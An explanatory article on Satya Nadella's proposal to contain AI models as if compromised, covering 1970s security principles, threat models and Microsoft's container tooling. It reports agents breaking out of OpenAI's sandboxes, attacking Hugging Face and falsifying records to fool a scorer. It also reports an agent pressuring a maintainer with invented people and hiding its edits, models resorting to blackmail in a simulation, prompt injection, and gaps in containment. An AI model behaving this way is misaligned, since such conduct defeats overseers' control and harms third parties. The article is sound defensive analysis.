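# Satya Nadella's proposal to contain AI models in companies as if they were compromised

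## What Nadella proposed and the older ideas behind it

On 10 October 2026 Satya Nadella, the chairman and chief executive of Microsoft, published *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, a short essay on how companies should run advanced AI models. Nadella (2026) argued that a company should assume from the outset that any model it uses is compromised, and should therefore keep the power to grant permissions, record actions and stop tasks in systems outside the model. The phrase "insider risk" comes from corporate security, where it means the danger that someone with authorised access, such as an employee or contractor, will do harm, whether on purpose or not.

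A model is a trained AI system that produces text, code and decisions. Nadella does not define "compromised", but his argument only works if the word covers any model that no longer reliably serves the company, whether because of error, attack, tampering or aims of its own. He also uses "Super Intelligence" loosely, applying it to systems that companies already run. Other writers usually reserve the term for a future AI that surpasses people at nearly everything.

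### The argument

Nadella starts from a difference between models and ordinary software. When a payroll program underpays someone, an engineer can trace the error to specific code and correct it. Nadella thinks engineers cannot do this with a large model. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts, and engineers cannot attribute a given output to particular weights or training data. Companies nonetheless give these models their most sensitive data and let them take actions the business depends on.

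Nadella next argues that a company that uses a model (the deployer) is responsible for what the model does on its behalf, whatever assurances it has from the company that supplied the model (the provider). Much of the essay depends on this claim. If the deployer is responsible, and can neither inspect the model's workings nor rely on the provider's word, it has to exercise control through everything around the model. Nadella writes that "we need to separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it", meaning that a company may buy intelligence from outside but should decide for itself what that intelligence can access.

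Nadella then sets aside "the hard problem of alignment", which is getting an AI system to pursue the aims people intend for it, and turns to engineering. Models are non-deterministic, meaning the same request can produce different results, but the system around a model can be far more predictable. Nadella wants companies to surround models with deterministic software, human controls and reliable operating procedures, and wants the industry to write new standards where existing ones fall short. The essay bases its approach on how companies have handled powerful insiders for decades, by establishing identity, limiting privileges, logging activity and setting boundaries.

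One way to monitor a model is to read its reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, in which many models work through a problem before answering. Nadella calls access to this text "non-negotiable" and rejects "neuralese", a nickname for reasoning in a model's internal numbers rather than in readable words, as an excuse for opacity. Yet the trace is not dependable evidence, because nobody knows how to make a model's outputs consistently faithful to what produced them. Nadella also recommends using models to test and verify one another, but warns that a company may end up with "nested black boxes", one opaque system watching another. Both methods still rely on what a model writes. Nadella concludes that the controls over access and action must sit outside the model.

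### How a request passes through the system

On its own, a model only turns input into output. An agent is a model joined to software that lets it take actions over many steps. The harness is the software that runs this work by feeding the model information and passing on its requests. The action space is everything the agent can do, such as reading a folder or making a payment. "Control layer" is a convenient name for the systems outside the model that grant permissions, record actions and stop tasks, since Nadella has no single name for them.

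Suppose a clerk tells an agent to settle a supplier's invoice. The harness sends the model the clerk's instruction and a list of available actions, and the model returns a text request to open the supplier's folder. Before anything is opened, the harness passes the request to the control layer, which checks whether this agent may read that folder, records the request and the decision, and allows the read. The harness then gives the model the invoice, and the model returns a request to pay 4,000 euros. The company's rules let the agent pay up to 1,000 euros without approval, so the control layer holds the payment and alerts a manager, who can approve it, refuse it or end the task.

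The control layer held the payment without checking why the model had requested it. It would have done the same if a fraudster had hidden an instruction in the invoice, an attack that security engineers call prompt injection. This makes the design attractive but also limits it, since a fraudulent payment of 900 euros would have gone through.

Nadella asks companies to separate the model from the harness and from the action space, and to put controls and safeguards outside the model. He leaves it to the builder to decide how far outside. A harness and a permission check can run as one program on one machine, and if an agent that writes code can edit that program, it can change the permission check, so the model and its controls aren't really separate.

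### The seven principles

The essay's practical content is a list of seven principles:

1. Model diversity: a company should not let an important outcome depend on one model alone, or let a model verify its own work.
2. Observing everything: every meaningful action should leave tamper-proof evidence that people can read, so that they can reconstruct how an outcome came about without the model's own account of it.
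3. Verifiability: the company should test the entire system continuously, and should include failures, attacks, unusual cases and system changes as well as tasks that succeed.
4. Independent controls: each organisation should be able to determine for itself what a model can reach and do.
5. Independent auditability: no one model should have power over both what a system does and the evidence that people need to judge it.
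6. Containment: the company should treat the model as compromised from the start and limit it accordingly, and an authorised person should always have the power to pause it or shut it down in the middle of a task.
7. Incident disclosure: after a failure or a compromise, those affected should hear of it promptly, and the industry should learn what went wrong, which controls failed and how to prevent a repetition, including details of implementation that change how agents behave while running.

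Nadella introduces all seven as principles of observability, though the fourth and sixth are more about controlling the model than observing it. The sixth also combines two different safeguards, and a company could have either one without the other. Containment from the start means having limits in place before anything goes wrong, and they work even if nobody is watching. Nadella then compares containment to an "emergency brake", which helps only if someone notices the trouble in time and is able to use the brake.

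Nadella does not say which actions are "meaningful" enough to record or how quickly a pause must take effect, so whoever builds the system has to decide. A "tamper-proof" record is also a demanding requirement. Engineers more often promise a tamper-evident log, which lets them detect later changes.

### The principle from the 1970s

To support the call for outside controls, Nadella cites a security principle that he traces to the 1970s. Under it, no program should have a way around the mechanisms that enforce its permissions, or any power to change them. He names no source, but the most likely one is the reference monitor, which Anderson (1972) described for the US Air Force in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*.

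The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Until then, it had put a barrier around each system and its users, and had cleared everyone inside for the most secret material the system held. Sharing removed that protection. Anderson and a panel of specialists therefore planned for what they called a malicious user, someone with legitimate access who writes programs to subvert the operating system on which security depends. This user is already an insider, so the comparison in Nadella's title has a longer history in computing than he indicates in the essay.

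The panel's answer was to check every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what an outside authority had permitted. The reference monitor is the name for this idea, and Anderson called the hardware and software that carry it out the reference validation mechanism. The permissions form a matrix. Each row is a subject (a user or a program), each column is an object (a file, a device or another program), and each cell M[s, o] holds the privileges that subject s has over object o. A request by s to use privilege p on o succeeds only if p is in M[s, o]. For the invoice agent, part of the matrix might look like this:

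| Subject | Supplier folder | Payment system | The matrix itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | read | pay up to 1,000 euros | none |
| Accounts manager | read, write | pay, approve | none |
| Security administrator | none | none | read, write |

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the check can grant itself any access. In the example, the agent must have no access to the last column, either directly or through another program it can change. The mechanism must also run on every access. If an agent finds the bank password in a file it may read and uses it to pay the supplier through the bank's website, the payment bypasses the check even though the matrix is unchanged. Anderson added that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards as the mechanism.

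The remaining requirement is that the mechanism be small enough to analyze and test completely, because people have grounds for saying that it works in all cases only if they can examine all of it. Anderson had little faith in break-in attempts as a substitute. The "tiger teams" that made them had succeeded in every known case, but a failed attempt would not have shown that the system was secure.

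One of Anderson's examples shows how the requirements apply together. On the HIS 635, a commercial computer of the time, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the program had to call the operating system, GCOS III, to read or write data, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not cover every access. Treating GCOS III as part of the mechanism would not have met the requirements either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyze completely, and testers had already broken into it several times. An agent's harness can have the same flaw if it confines the agent tightly but lets it call a helper program with much wider permissions.

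Nadella's one-sentence version of the principle covers bypassing and tampering, but it omits the requirement that the control be small enough to analyse completely. The principle of verifiability does not supply that requirement, since continuous testing is close to what the tiger teams did. The omission matters because anyone building a control layer may be tempted to let a second model decide which requests look safe. Such a model may catch things that fixed rules miss, but nobody can analyse it completely. By Anderson's standard, a small piece of ordinary code should make the final decision on a permission.

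Anderson also stated that the concept assumes the system has correctly identified every user, that physical security and communications are sound, and that the hardware works. The panel thought a system had little chance of becoming secure later if its designers had not built security in from the beginning, which gives some weight to Nadella's insistence on containing a model "from the start".

### Least privilege

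A reference monitor enforces whatever the matrix contains. If the matrix gives the invoice agent access to every folder and unlimited payments, even a flawless monitor will permit disastrous actions. The classic rule for filling in the cells is the principle of least privilege, which comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial paper by two computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Under this principle, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Levchenko (2017) reproduced the page containing the rule in *Principles*, slides for a university course in computer security.

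The paper's main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. Neither reason depends on malice, which fits Nadella's claim that models need containment even without it. An agent's "job" is hard to define, however. A payroll program does the same thing every month, but an agent told to sort out a supplier's complaint may need the order history, the mailbox or the power to issue a refund, and nobody knows in advance which.

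Least privilege was one of eight design principles in the paper, and several of the others overlap with Anderson's requirements. "Complete mediation" means checking every access, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Under this principle, any system that saves time by remembering an earlier answer is suspect, because the permission may have changed since. "Economy of mechanism" means keeping the design small and simple. The paper's reason is that ordinary users do not try improper routes, so ordinary use does not reveal a flaw that lets someone in. Engineers have to find such flaws by line-by-line inspection, which they can do only if the design is small. Nadella's reference to the 1970s would also fit this paper, although the pairing of bypass and tampering is closer to Anderson.

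Two more of the eight principles apply directly to agents. "Fail-safe defaults" means that a program has no access until someone grants it, so if a company adds a payment function next month, the agent cannot use it until a person allows it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* compares this to a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter through and staff may use only in an emergency. The 1975 paper credits the idea to E. Glaser, who later chaired Anderson's panel. "Separation of privilege" requires two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no single accident or deception is enough. The manager's approval of the 4,000-euro payment is a second key.

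### What the essay leaves open, and the first responses

Nadella announced no product in the essay and gave no timetable or technical specification. He wrote that more advanced models will need more advanced containment technologies and that the industry should standardise on them, but he named none. Because the proposal sets alignment aside, companies can adopt it whether or not they believe models can be made trustworthy. He concluded that the best system will "enable us to trust the model the least".

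Nadella also posted the text on X, where Elon Musk and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI responded to it, as Constantin reported in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (2026). *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for 'Emergency Brake' on Advanced AI* (2026), a Bloomberg story in the Deccan Chronicle, presented the brake as a way to keep agents from "going rogue" and linked the essay to incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed in the preceding months. Nadella's own argument applies to any capable model that has access to important systems and can make mistakes, even if it has not gone rogue.

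## Deciding what a compromised model could do

Before a company builds a control layer, it needs what security engineers call a threat model, a description of who or what might cause harm, what access they would use and how much damage they could do. Nadella only outlines one, naming mistakes and compromise as the things to guard against. A builder needs more detail, because a control that catches mistakes may not stop fraud.

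Suppose a company's agent reads suppliers' email and pays about 40 invoices a day, averaging 2,000 euros each, from an account that holds 3 million euros. On a normal day the agent pays out about 80,000 euros, so the account holds more than seven weeks' worth of payments. The company has not yet limited what the agent may pay, so it could lose all 3 million whatever the cause, but what is likely to happen depends a great deal on the cause.

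### Four meanings of "compromised"

The model behind this agent could stop serving the company reliably in four ways:

| Case | Who acts | Access used | Possible harm to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The agent, with nobody wishing harm | Its ordinary power to pay | It reads "2.000,00" without the punctuation and pays 200,000 euros |
| Prompt injection | An outsider who can email the company | The agent's mailbox, then its power to pay | Hidden text in an invoice makes it send 50,000 euros to a new account |
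| Tampering | Someone who can alter the model or the software around it | Everything the agent can reach | It works normally for months, then empties the account on a chosen date |
| Aims the company did not set | The model, through the agent | Everything the agent can reach, and anything more it can find | It finds a manager's password in an email and approves a payment that the manager had put on hold |

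Two of Nadella's principles, verifiability and model diversity, apply most directly to honest mistakes. Verifiability means testing the system on tricky invoices before real ones arrive, and model diversity means that a different model, which may not make the same mistake, can check the amount.

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in text the agent reads, and the agent follows them. The attacker doesn't need an account at the company, because the agent's permissions are enough. This differs from an ordinary forged invoice, which would deceive a human clerk just as well. The principle of independent controls matters most here, since the company can set in advance which bank accounts may receive money, and no email can change that. Verifiability also matters, as long as the tests include attacks.

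Tampering can happen at the provider, at a contractor or inside the company. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper by a specialist in personnel security and an AI researcher, describes a contractor who builds in a backdoor, a hidden means of changing the system's behaviour later. It also cites an experiment in which researchers trained models to start behaving differently on a certain date, and further safety training failed to remove all of the deception. Well-meaning developers can also tamper with a system by accident, by repeatedly editing its standing instructions until it no longer behaves as it once did, which Martin and Mercer call "prompt-rot". Model diversity helps against tampering because a company with a second model can stop using the first. Incident disclosure helps because another customer of the same provider may discover the problem earlier.

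A model's own aim could be as simple as clearing more invoices. If the company rates its agent by the number it clears, the agent might use the password in the mailbox to get past a hold on an invoice. Containment is the principle that applies most directly. Independent auditability also applies, because an agent that gets round one control may also alter the evidence.

A payment limit works in all four cases because it does not depend on the reason for the payment, but the reason matters when the company decides how tight the limit should be. A limit of 10,000 euros would stop the misread invoice, and the next misreading would be no more likely to fall just below the limit, since errors do not adapt to controls. A fraudster who learns of the limit will stay under it. One false invoice of 2,000 euros a day would raise the daily count from 40 to 41 and cost 500,000 euros over a year of 250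 working days. A model with unwanted aims could do the same, and could also probe the controls from inside.

Testing has a similar weakness. The company can run the agent on a thousand old invoices to estimate how often it makes mistakes, but the company learns little from this about an attack that nobody has tried yet.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The fourth case was mostly confined to laboratory experiments until July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to exploit a weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. OpenAI had left some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without internet access.

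Many of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The discussion was itself a breach, in which stuck agents had found that they could leave messages in a shared service that OpenAI provided for installing software. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, later examined the messages and the agents' reasoning traces. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

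The traces suggest that the agents were mainly looking for clues to how OpenAI scored the test. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but reasoned that the scorer would disqualify a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how flags were obtained, so the agents gained nothing from the break-in.

OpenAI reported that, between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets in Hugging Face's production system, reached limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July, the day agents also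 gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters.

Two technical boundaries had failed, one between the agents and one between them and the internet. OpenAI had given the agents separate sandboxes but a shared service with a shared login, and in May agents had set up an earlier message board without exploiting any flaw. The sandboxes had no open route to the internet, but the service did because it had to fetch software, and agents exploited flaws in the service to send requests through it. Anderson had found the same weakness half a century earlier in GCOS III, which had wider permissions than the programs that called on it.

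People also missed a chance to intervene. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the service as a message board and a route into the network. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. After the service crashed in early July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, although the leaders of its response did not yet understand why the message board mattered.

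The four cases in the table were harder to separate in this incident. The agents pursued an aim that OpenAI had not set, but they also took orders from one another, which had much the same effect as prompt injection. One agent reasoned that it should not attack Hugging Face's real systems, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued. Some agents refused, but METR found that more than 90% joined in among the 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR reviewed also contained falsified records of actions. The agents were running small trials of a method for deceiving the automated scorer, which would also mislead a person reading the record.

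If the invoice company runs a second agent to place orders and gives both agents the same mailbox, the mailbox is a similar shared service. A fraudster's instructions to one agent could then reach the other in what looks like a message from a colleague.

METR's findings on motive are less certain than the fact that the break-in happened. Two METR investigators and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period they could cover and agreed with them on seven questions, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The transcripts were so long that the investigators gave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents made errors, some of which the investigators did not notice for some time.

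The incident also happened in testing, not in ordinary company use. The agents ran without the standing instructions, safety filters and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the ordinary ChatGPT harness and instructions could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. Although this is OpenAI's own figure for a single test, it is a good reason not to assume that an agent that pays invoices would behave as the 700 agents did. A company that writes its own harness would have to find out whether it gets the same protection.

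### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of failure in the same month. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, took 17 of the actions in its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in its 35 runs.

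In the most serious sequence, an agent running Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents did not break out of their sandbox, and AISI saw no attempt to do so. AISI misjudged how much access was safe, because it had formed its judgement with earlier models and had not revised it quickly enough. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, and AISI ended all the runs within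 an hour.

OpenAI's agents got past the mechanisms meant to contain them. At AISI, even flawless mechanisms would not have prevented the harmful actions, because the permissions already allowed them. The invoice company currently has the same problem as AISI, because its agent is allowed to pay anyone any amount and could empty the account without breaking a rule.

Mythos 5's behavior is harder to classify. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the permitted scope, but in others it had everything it needed and behaved the same way. When AISI published its report, it could not yet tell how far the agent had treated the real people as part of a fictional exercise. If the agent had done so throughout, the incident would be closer to honest error than to the pursuit of an unwanted aim. A company would want to know this before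 using the model again, but the maintainer would have received the same malicious code either way.

Instructions alone can be a weak boundary. Anthropic reported four other incidents, all in tests by the same outside partner, in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Likewise, if the invoice company tests its agent on the live payment system and tells it the payments aren't real, the money will still leave the account.

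None of these incidents came from a company's everyday use of a model. OpenAI stressed that its models' incidents in outside tests, including AISI's, occurred with reduced safeguards that did not reflect ordinary deployment, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. The incidents are also a poor guide to how often fraudsters inject instructions or how often someone tampers with a model before a company buys it. They do add to the threat model for prompt injection the possibility that an AI system could send a poisoned email. An agent in AISI's test tried to plant malicious instructions where other AI systems might find and follow them.

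### How far the comparison with employees holds

The agent in AISI's test used legitimate access for an illegitimate purpose, much as a dishonest employee might. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in June, four months before Nadella, in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*. In that memorandum, from the safety lab Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, they urged the US government to treat the models it uses for sensitive work as insider risks.

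Pistillo and colleagues started from the official definition, under which an insider has authorised access and takes actions that can do damage, intentionally or not. Models increasingly have that access, including on classified military networks. In experiments, models have leaked information, sabotaged tasks and lied about what they did, and they also make ordinary mistakes. The researchers concluded that the risk from a model is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from a person. Yet most official programmes define an insider as a person, which leaves models out. The memorandum recommended testing each model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously, and adding controls that prevent harm even if the model evades the tests and monitoring.

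This definition is useful to the invoice company because it covers both a misread amount and a stolen password without requiring anyone to determine what the model intended. But the risks may differ in size and require different remedies. Most of the memorandum's evidence of misconduct came from research settings, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledged that a model may not behave at work as it does in a controlled adversarial test.

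Martin and Mercer compared human and AI insiders by how deliberate their actions are, how much outsiders direct them, how well they hide, when they turn harmful, what access they have and how competent they are. Some of the problems with human insiders also apply to AI. Employees tend to collect permissions as they change jobs, and an AI system might similarly gain access by persuading a systems manager that it cannot do its work without it.

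Other parts of personnel security apply poorly to AI models. Employees can face dismissal or prosecution, but it is unclear whether anyone could meaningfully hold an AI system accountable. Security staff already struggle to find reliable warning signs in people, and they know even less about what to look for in a model. But testers can run many trials on a model in a day, which they could never do with a job applicant.

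Martin and Mercer also showed that security specialists disagree about the word "insider". They define an insider as someone who betrays trust. Since 2023, the UK's national authority for personnel security has applied the word to anyone who has, or once had, authorised access or knowledge. Nadella's argument uses both ideas. He calls every model with important access a risk, then asks companies to assume that it has already turned against them. A company can assume this about software without hurting morale, whereas few employees would tolerate it.

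Another difference is in numbers and speed. Companies usually protect themselves from outsiders with fixed, automatic rules. For example, a bank's website should not show a customer someone else's balance, whatever the customer types. Employees need much broader access, so companies rely more on people to control them. A colleague approves a sensitive command, a reviewer reads new code, and an investigator follows up anything odd. This is practical because there are far fewer employees than customers, and because an employee who gets caught rarely gets a second try.

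AI agents can combine the hard parts of both problems. They may need an employee's broad access, but they can be as numerous as customers and act far faster than the people who would review them. METR's investigators had to hand much of their reading to other agents for this reason. A company that catches one dishonest clerk out of 40 can dismiss that clerk and keep the other 39, but 40 agents running on the same model share its faults.

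What a compromised model could do depends on how much access its job needs. An agent that maintains a company's software may have to read and change almost anything, and fixed rules will not cover all of it. An agent that pays invoices needs less access, so the company can give it a short list of permitted actions, much as a bank does with a customer, and have employees review only unusual payments. The company will face commercial pressure to widen the list, because every request that waits for a person delays the work.

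At least one remedy from work on human insider risk seems to apply to models too. Employees who have a proper way to raise a problem may be less likely to act on their own, and Francesca Gomez tested a version of this idea on ten models in a 2025 preprint. In a simulated scenario where they could resort to blackmail, the models did so 38.73% of the time on average. The rate fell to 1.21% when Gomez offered them an external channel for escalating the problem.

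The result fits OpenAI's finding that its agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, and OpenAI now plans to reward models for stopping safely or asking for clarification. But Gomez's experiment simulated one kind of misconduct, and the models could ignore the channel. It did not test whether anyone could stop an agent that had already begun to act. The invoice company could cheaply give its agent a way to refer a disputed invoice to a manager, and the agent might then force fewer payments through. But the channel would not stop a payment if the agent forced it through anyway.

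## Setting permissions outside the model

The invoice agent can still pay anyone any amount, because nothing outside the model blocks a payment. To change that, the company has to give the agent its own identity, list what its job requires, turn the list into a policy, enforce the policy at a point the agent cannot alter, and keep passwords and keys out of the model's reach. Each step depends on the ones before it. For example, a payment limit for the agent has no effect if the payment system cannot distinguish the agent from the clerk it works for.

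### From an identity to a policy

Many agents run under the account of the person who started them. When a clerk starts such an agent, its requests look the same as the clerk's to a file server or payment system, so the agent can do everything the clerk can, and the records show the clerk's name. *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* (Nair, 2026) describes how this can defeat an existing security control. If a company blocks an employee from its email because the employee's laptop fails a security check, the employee may still get a message by asking an agent to fetch it.

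If the agent has its own identity, the email system can apply a separate rule to it, and the company can withdraw its access without locking out the clerk. Agents with different jobs also need different identities. OpenAI's test agents shared a login to the service they used as a message board. If an agent that makes payments and an agent that places orders shared a login, the company could not give them different permissions. Each identity should be tied to the job rather than the model, so that the company can replace the model without rewriting its permissions or accidentally widening them.

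The builder can then go through the job step by step and note what each step uses. The invoice agent has to read one mailbox, the purchase orders and the supplier register, and submit payments. It does not have to change the register, browse the web or read the rest of the company's email. The builder should start with a short list of permissions and add to it, because a missing permission soon causes a refused request that someone will notice, while an unnecessary one causes no error and an attacker may be the first to find it.

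A policy has to consist of rules that ordinary software can check without using judgement. "Pay only genuine invoices" fails this test. The company could instead adopt these rules:

- The agent may pay only bank accounts in the supplier register.
- No payment may exceed 10,000 euros.
- The agent's payments may not exceed 100,000 euros a day in total.
- Any other payment waits for a manager.

### Where the rules have to sit

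Putting these rules in the agent's standing instructions, the text that the harness gives the model before each task, is the easiest option, but it does not restrict what the agent can do. The model receives the instructions, the invoice and anything hidden in the invoice as text, and responds to all of it. Training makes the model likely to give the company's instructions priority but does not guarantee that it will. Microsoft's October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), states that "An agent cannot be its own security authority." A payment system with a limit of 10,000, by contrast, will refuse a payment of 12,000 every time.

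Approvals have the same problem. If the agent reports that a manager has agreed to a payment, the report is only more text from the model, so the approval has to reach the payment system from the manager's own account. Telling the agent about the limits is still useful, because it will waste less time on requests that cannot succeed.

It is better to set permissions in the harness than in the prompt, but the harness needs protection too. It usually holds the login details for other systems, the list of available actions and the code that determines when a person must approve an action. An agent that writes and runs code could use it to read the login details or change the approval rules, so generated code needs a separate identity that has no access to the harness.

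Even a well-protected harness should not make the final decision, because it is a large program that developers change often and it has to process whatever text the model produces. A flaw in it could let an unusual response through. If the payment system checks the limits itself, it will reject a bad request from a faulty harness. This is the practical reason for Nadella's three-way separation of model, harness and action space. The separation is less convenient for the company, which has to maintain rules in each important system and not just in the harness.

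An agent can bypass these permissions if it obtains credentials, such as passwords, keys or login tokens. With the company's bank key, for example, it could transfer money without going through the payment system. The company should give that key only to a small payment service. The agent sends the service a supplier number and an amount. The service looks up the supplier's account, applies the limits and signs the transfer with the key, which the model never sees. The company also has to remove passwords from places the agent may read, including the mailbox where it could find a manager's password.

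### How Microsoft Execution Containers work

Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), an open-source program, applies some of these steps on a single computer. It runs all or part of an agent inside a container, which here means a set of limits that the operating system enforces. Microsoft made MXC generally available on 7 October 2026, three days before Nadella's essay. According to *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026), agents including OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot already supported it, and support for Anthropic's Claude Code was on the way.

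A developer declares which files a task may read or change, which network destinations it may contact and how it may use the computer's interface. MXC then chooses a suitable type of container, or uses the one the developer asked for, and translates the declaration into that container's controls. It runs the task and returns the output. The developer can put only the code the model generates in the container, or also include plug-ins, the harness or the whole agent.

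*MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026), based on a reading of the preview version's source code in June, traces how the default Windows container, the process container, enforces each kind of limit. Windows gives the container a security identity that starts with almost no access. MXC grants that identity access to the permitted folders and attaches firewall rules to it, so the rules restrict only the contained program. Windows creates the program suspended and starts it only after the restrictions are in place. The program also gets a fresh set of environment variables, the settings that programs commonly inherit from one another, so the keys that developers often store there do not pass into the container.

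The interface limits matter because a program can do harm without opening a file or a network connection. MXC can block a program from reading a password that someone has copied to the clipboard, or from simulating keystrokes to type a command into a window outside the container.

Microsoft's announcement illustrates the design with a coding agent that has to update a website. The agent needs to know how the production server, the one that customers use, is configured, but it has no business changing the configuration. The policy would look like this:

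| Resource | Agent's access |
|---|---|
| Website repository (the store of the site's code) | read and write |
| Tools for building and testing the site | run |
| Production server configuration | read |
| Everything else | none |

Suppose the agent decides that the quickest way to finish is to edit the production configuration. It writes a program that tries to open the file for writing, but Windows blocks the attempt because the container's identity may only read the file. As with a payment limit, the agent's reason makes no difference. Millward reported that an agent can then explain why it could not finish, look for a safe alternative or, where the software supports it, ask a user or administrator to act.

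The table leaves at least two ways around the restriction. Configuration files often contain passwords, and an agent allowed to read them could use a password on another system or copy it into the repository. Many companies also have software that installs whatever is in the repository on the production server. The agent is allowed to change the website's code, so it could put a change there and the software would install it in production with much wider permissions than the agent has. The company can close the first gap by moving passwords to a separate store, and the second by requiring a person to approve each installation.

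### Learning what an agent needs

In normal use, MXC enforces the policy and blocks whatever falls outside it. A developer who does not know what access a tool needs can run the tool in audit mode. MXC then records what it accesses and drafts a policy from the record. This works only for process containers, so developers who choose another type of container have to write their own policy.

Security tools often separate learning from a permissive mode, which reports violations of an existing policy without blocking them. *Kubewarden is expanding into runtime security* (Čermák and Krug, 2026) describes this separation in a different product that controls what programs may run on clusters of servers. The product first observes a program and proposes a policy, then reports violations so that a company can see what the policy would have broken, and only then starts to block them. MXC's audit mode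 combines learning and permissive modes, because it switches the sandbox off while it records. *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (CodeReport Global, 2026) notes that Microsoft's documentation warns developers never to use audit mode on untrusted code.

That warning is a problem for a company that follows Nadella and treats every model as compromised, because an agent that can do anything during the recording may do harm, and the draft policy will then permit the harmful action. It is safer to record the agent on a separate machine with invented data and no real credentials, and to have a person check the draft line by line. The draft will also omit permissions the agent rarely needs, such as access to last year's accounts at the end of the tax year.

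### The limits of the container

MXC controls what a program does on its own computer. CodeReport Global explained that it can stop a program from reaching an online service but cannot limit what an agent changes there once logged in. This is the main limitation for the invoice company. MXC could confine the agent to one folder and the payment service's network address, but only the payment service or the bank can cap a payment at 10,000 euros.

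The strength of the container also varies by machine. In the code Holmwood examined, MXC had three ways of enforcing the default Windows container and used the strongest one the machine supported. The strongest created the whole sandbox with a single call to Windows. The weakest edited the access lists on the computer's files and had to reverse the edits afterwards. CodeReport Global advised developers to test the exact system they plan to use and to stop the task if the isolation they need is missing.

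In June the project's documentation said that nobody should yet treat an MXC policy as a security boundary. Microsoft has since declared the product ready for general use, which commits the company to supporting it but is not independent evidence that it can withstand attack. The container also cannot meet Anderson's requirement that a control be small enough to analyse completely, because it depends on Windows, which is far larger than the operating system that failed his test in 1972.

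### Which of the promised links have shipped

With MXC alone, the developer chooses the limits, but a company also needs to impose limits on agents that others wrote. Microsoft promised in October that three of its products would "soon" help with this: Entra, which manages identities; Intune, which manages a company's devices; and Agent 365, which oversees a company's agents.

By late November the Intune link was the furthest along, though few companies could use it. Microsoft's *A guide to governing local AI agents with Intune* (2026), published on 17 November, explained how an administrator limits what an agent may do by marking folders as forbidden, read-only or open to changes, and by deciding whether the agent may use the network. When an agent asks Windows for a container, Windows refuses anything in the request that exceeds those limits. The first version covers process containers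 and begins with two agents, GitHub Copilot CLI and OpenAI Codex CLI. In a post on the same day, Microsoft (2026) described the policies as "rolling out", but three days later Nair reported that they were in private preview, open only to selected customers. Burgerhout's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) found that almost all the device-management announcements from Microsoft's November conference were previews of some kind.

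Agent 365 can already help a company find supported agents on its Windows computers, using information from Entra, Intune and Microsoft's security software. But in late November, Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* still stated that Entra "will help distinguish agent actions from human actions", so that feature had not yet arrived. A company that wants separate identities for agents on its employees' computers has to arrange them another way for now, such as by running each agent under its own Windows account.

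Windows also applies the Intune ceiling only when an agent requests a container, so an agent that never requests one avoids the check. Microsoft offers a second control for unwanted agents, in public preview, which blocks a computer from company resources if it has a forbidden program installed. That control recognises only programs installed in certain standard ways. Administrators cannot yet select editor extensions, standalone programs or packages from npm, a popular source of JavaScript software. Developers install many agents in these forms, so the two controls together do not provide the complete mediation described in the 1970s papers.

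### Processes, virtual machines and separate computers

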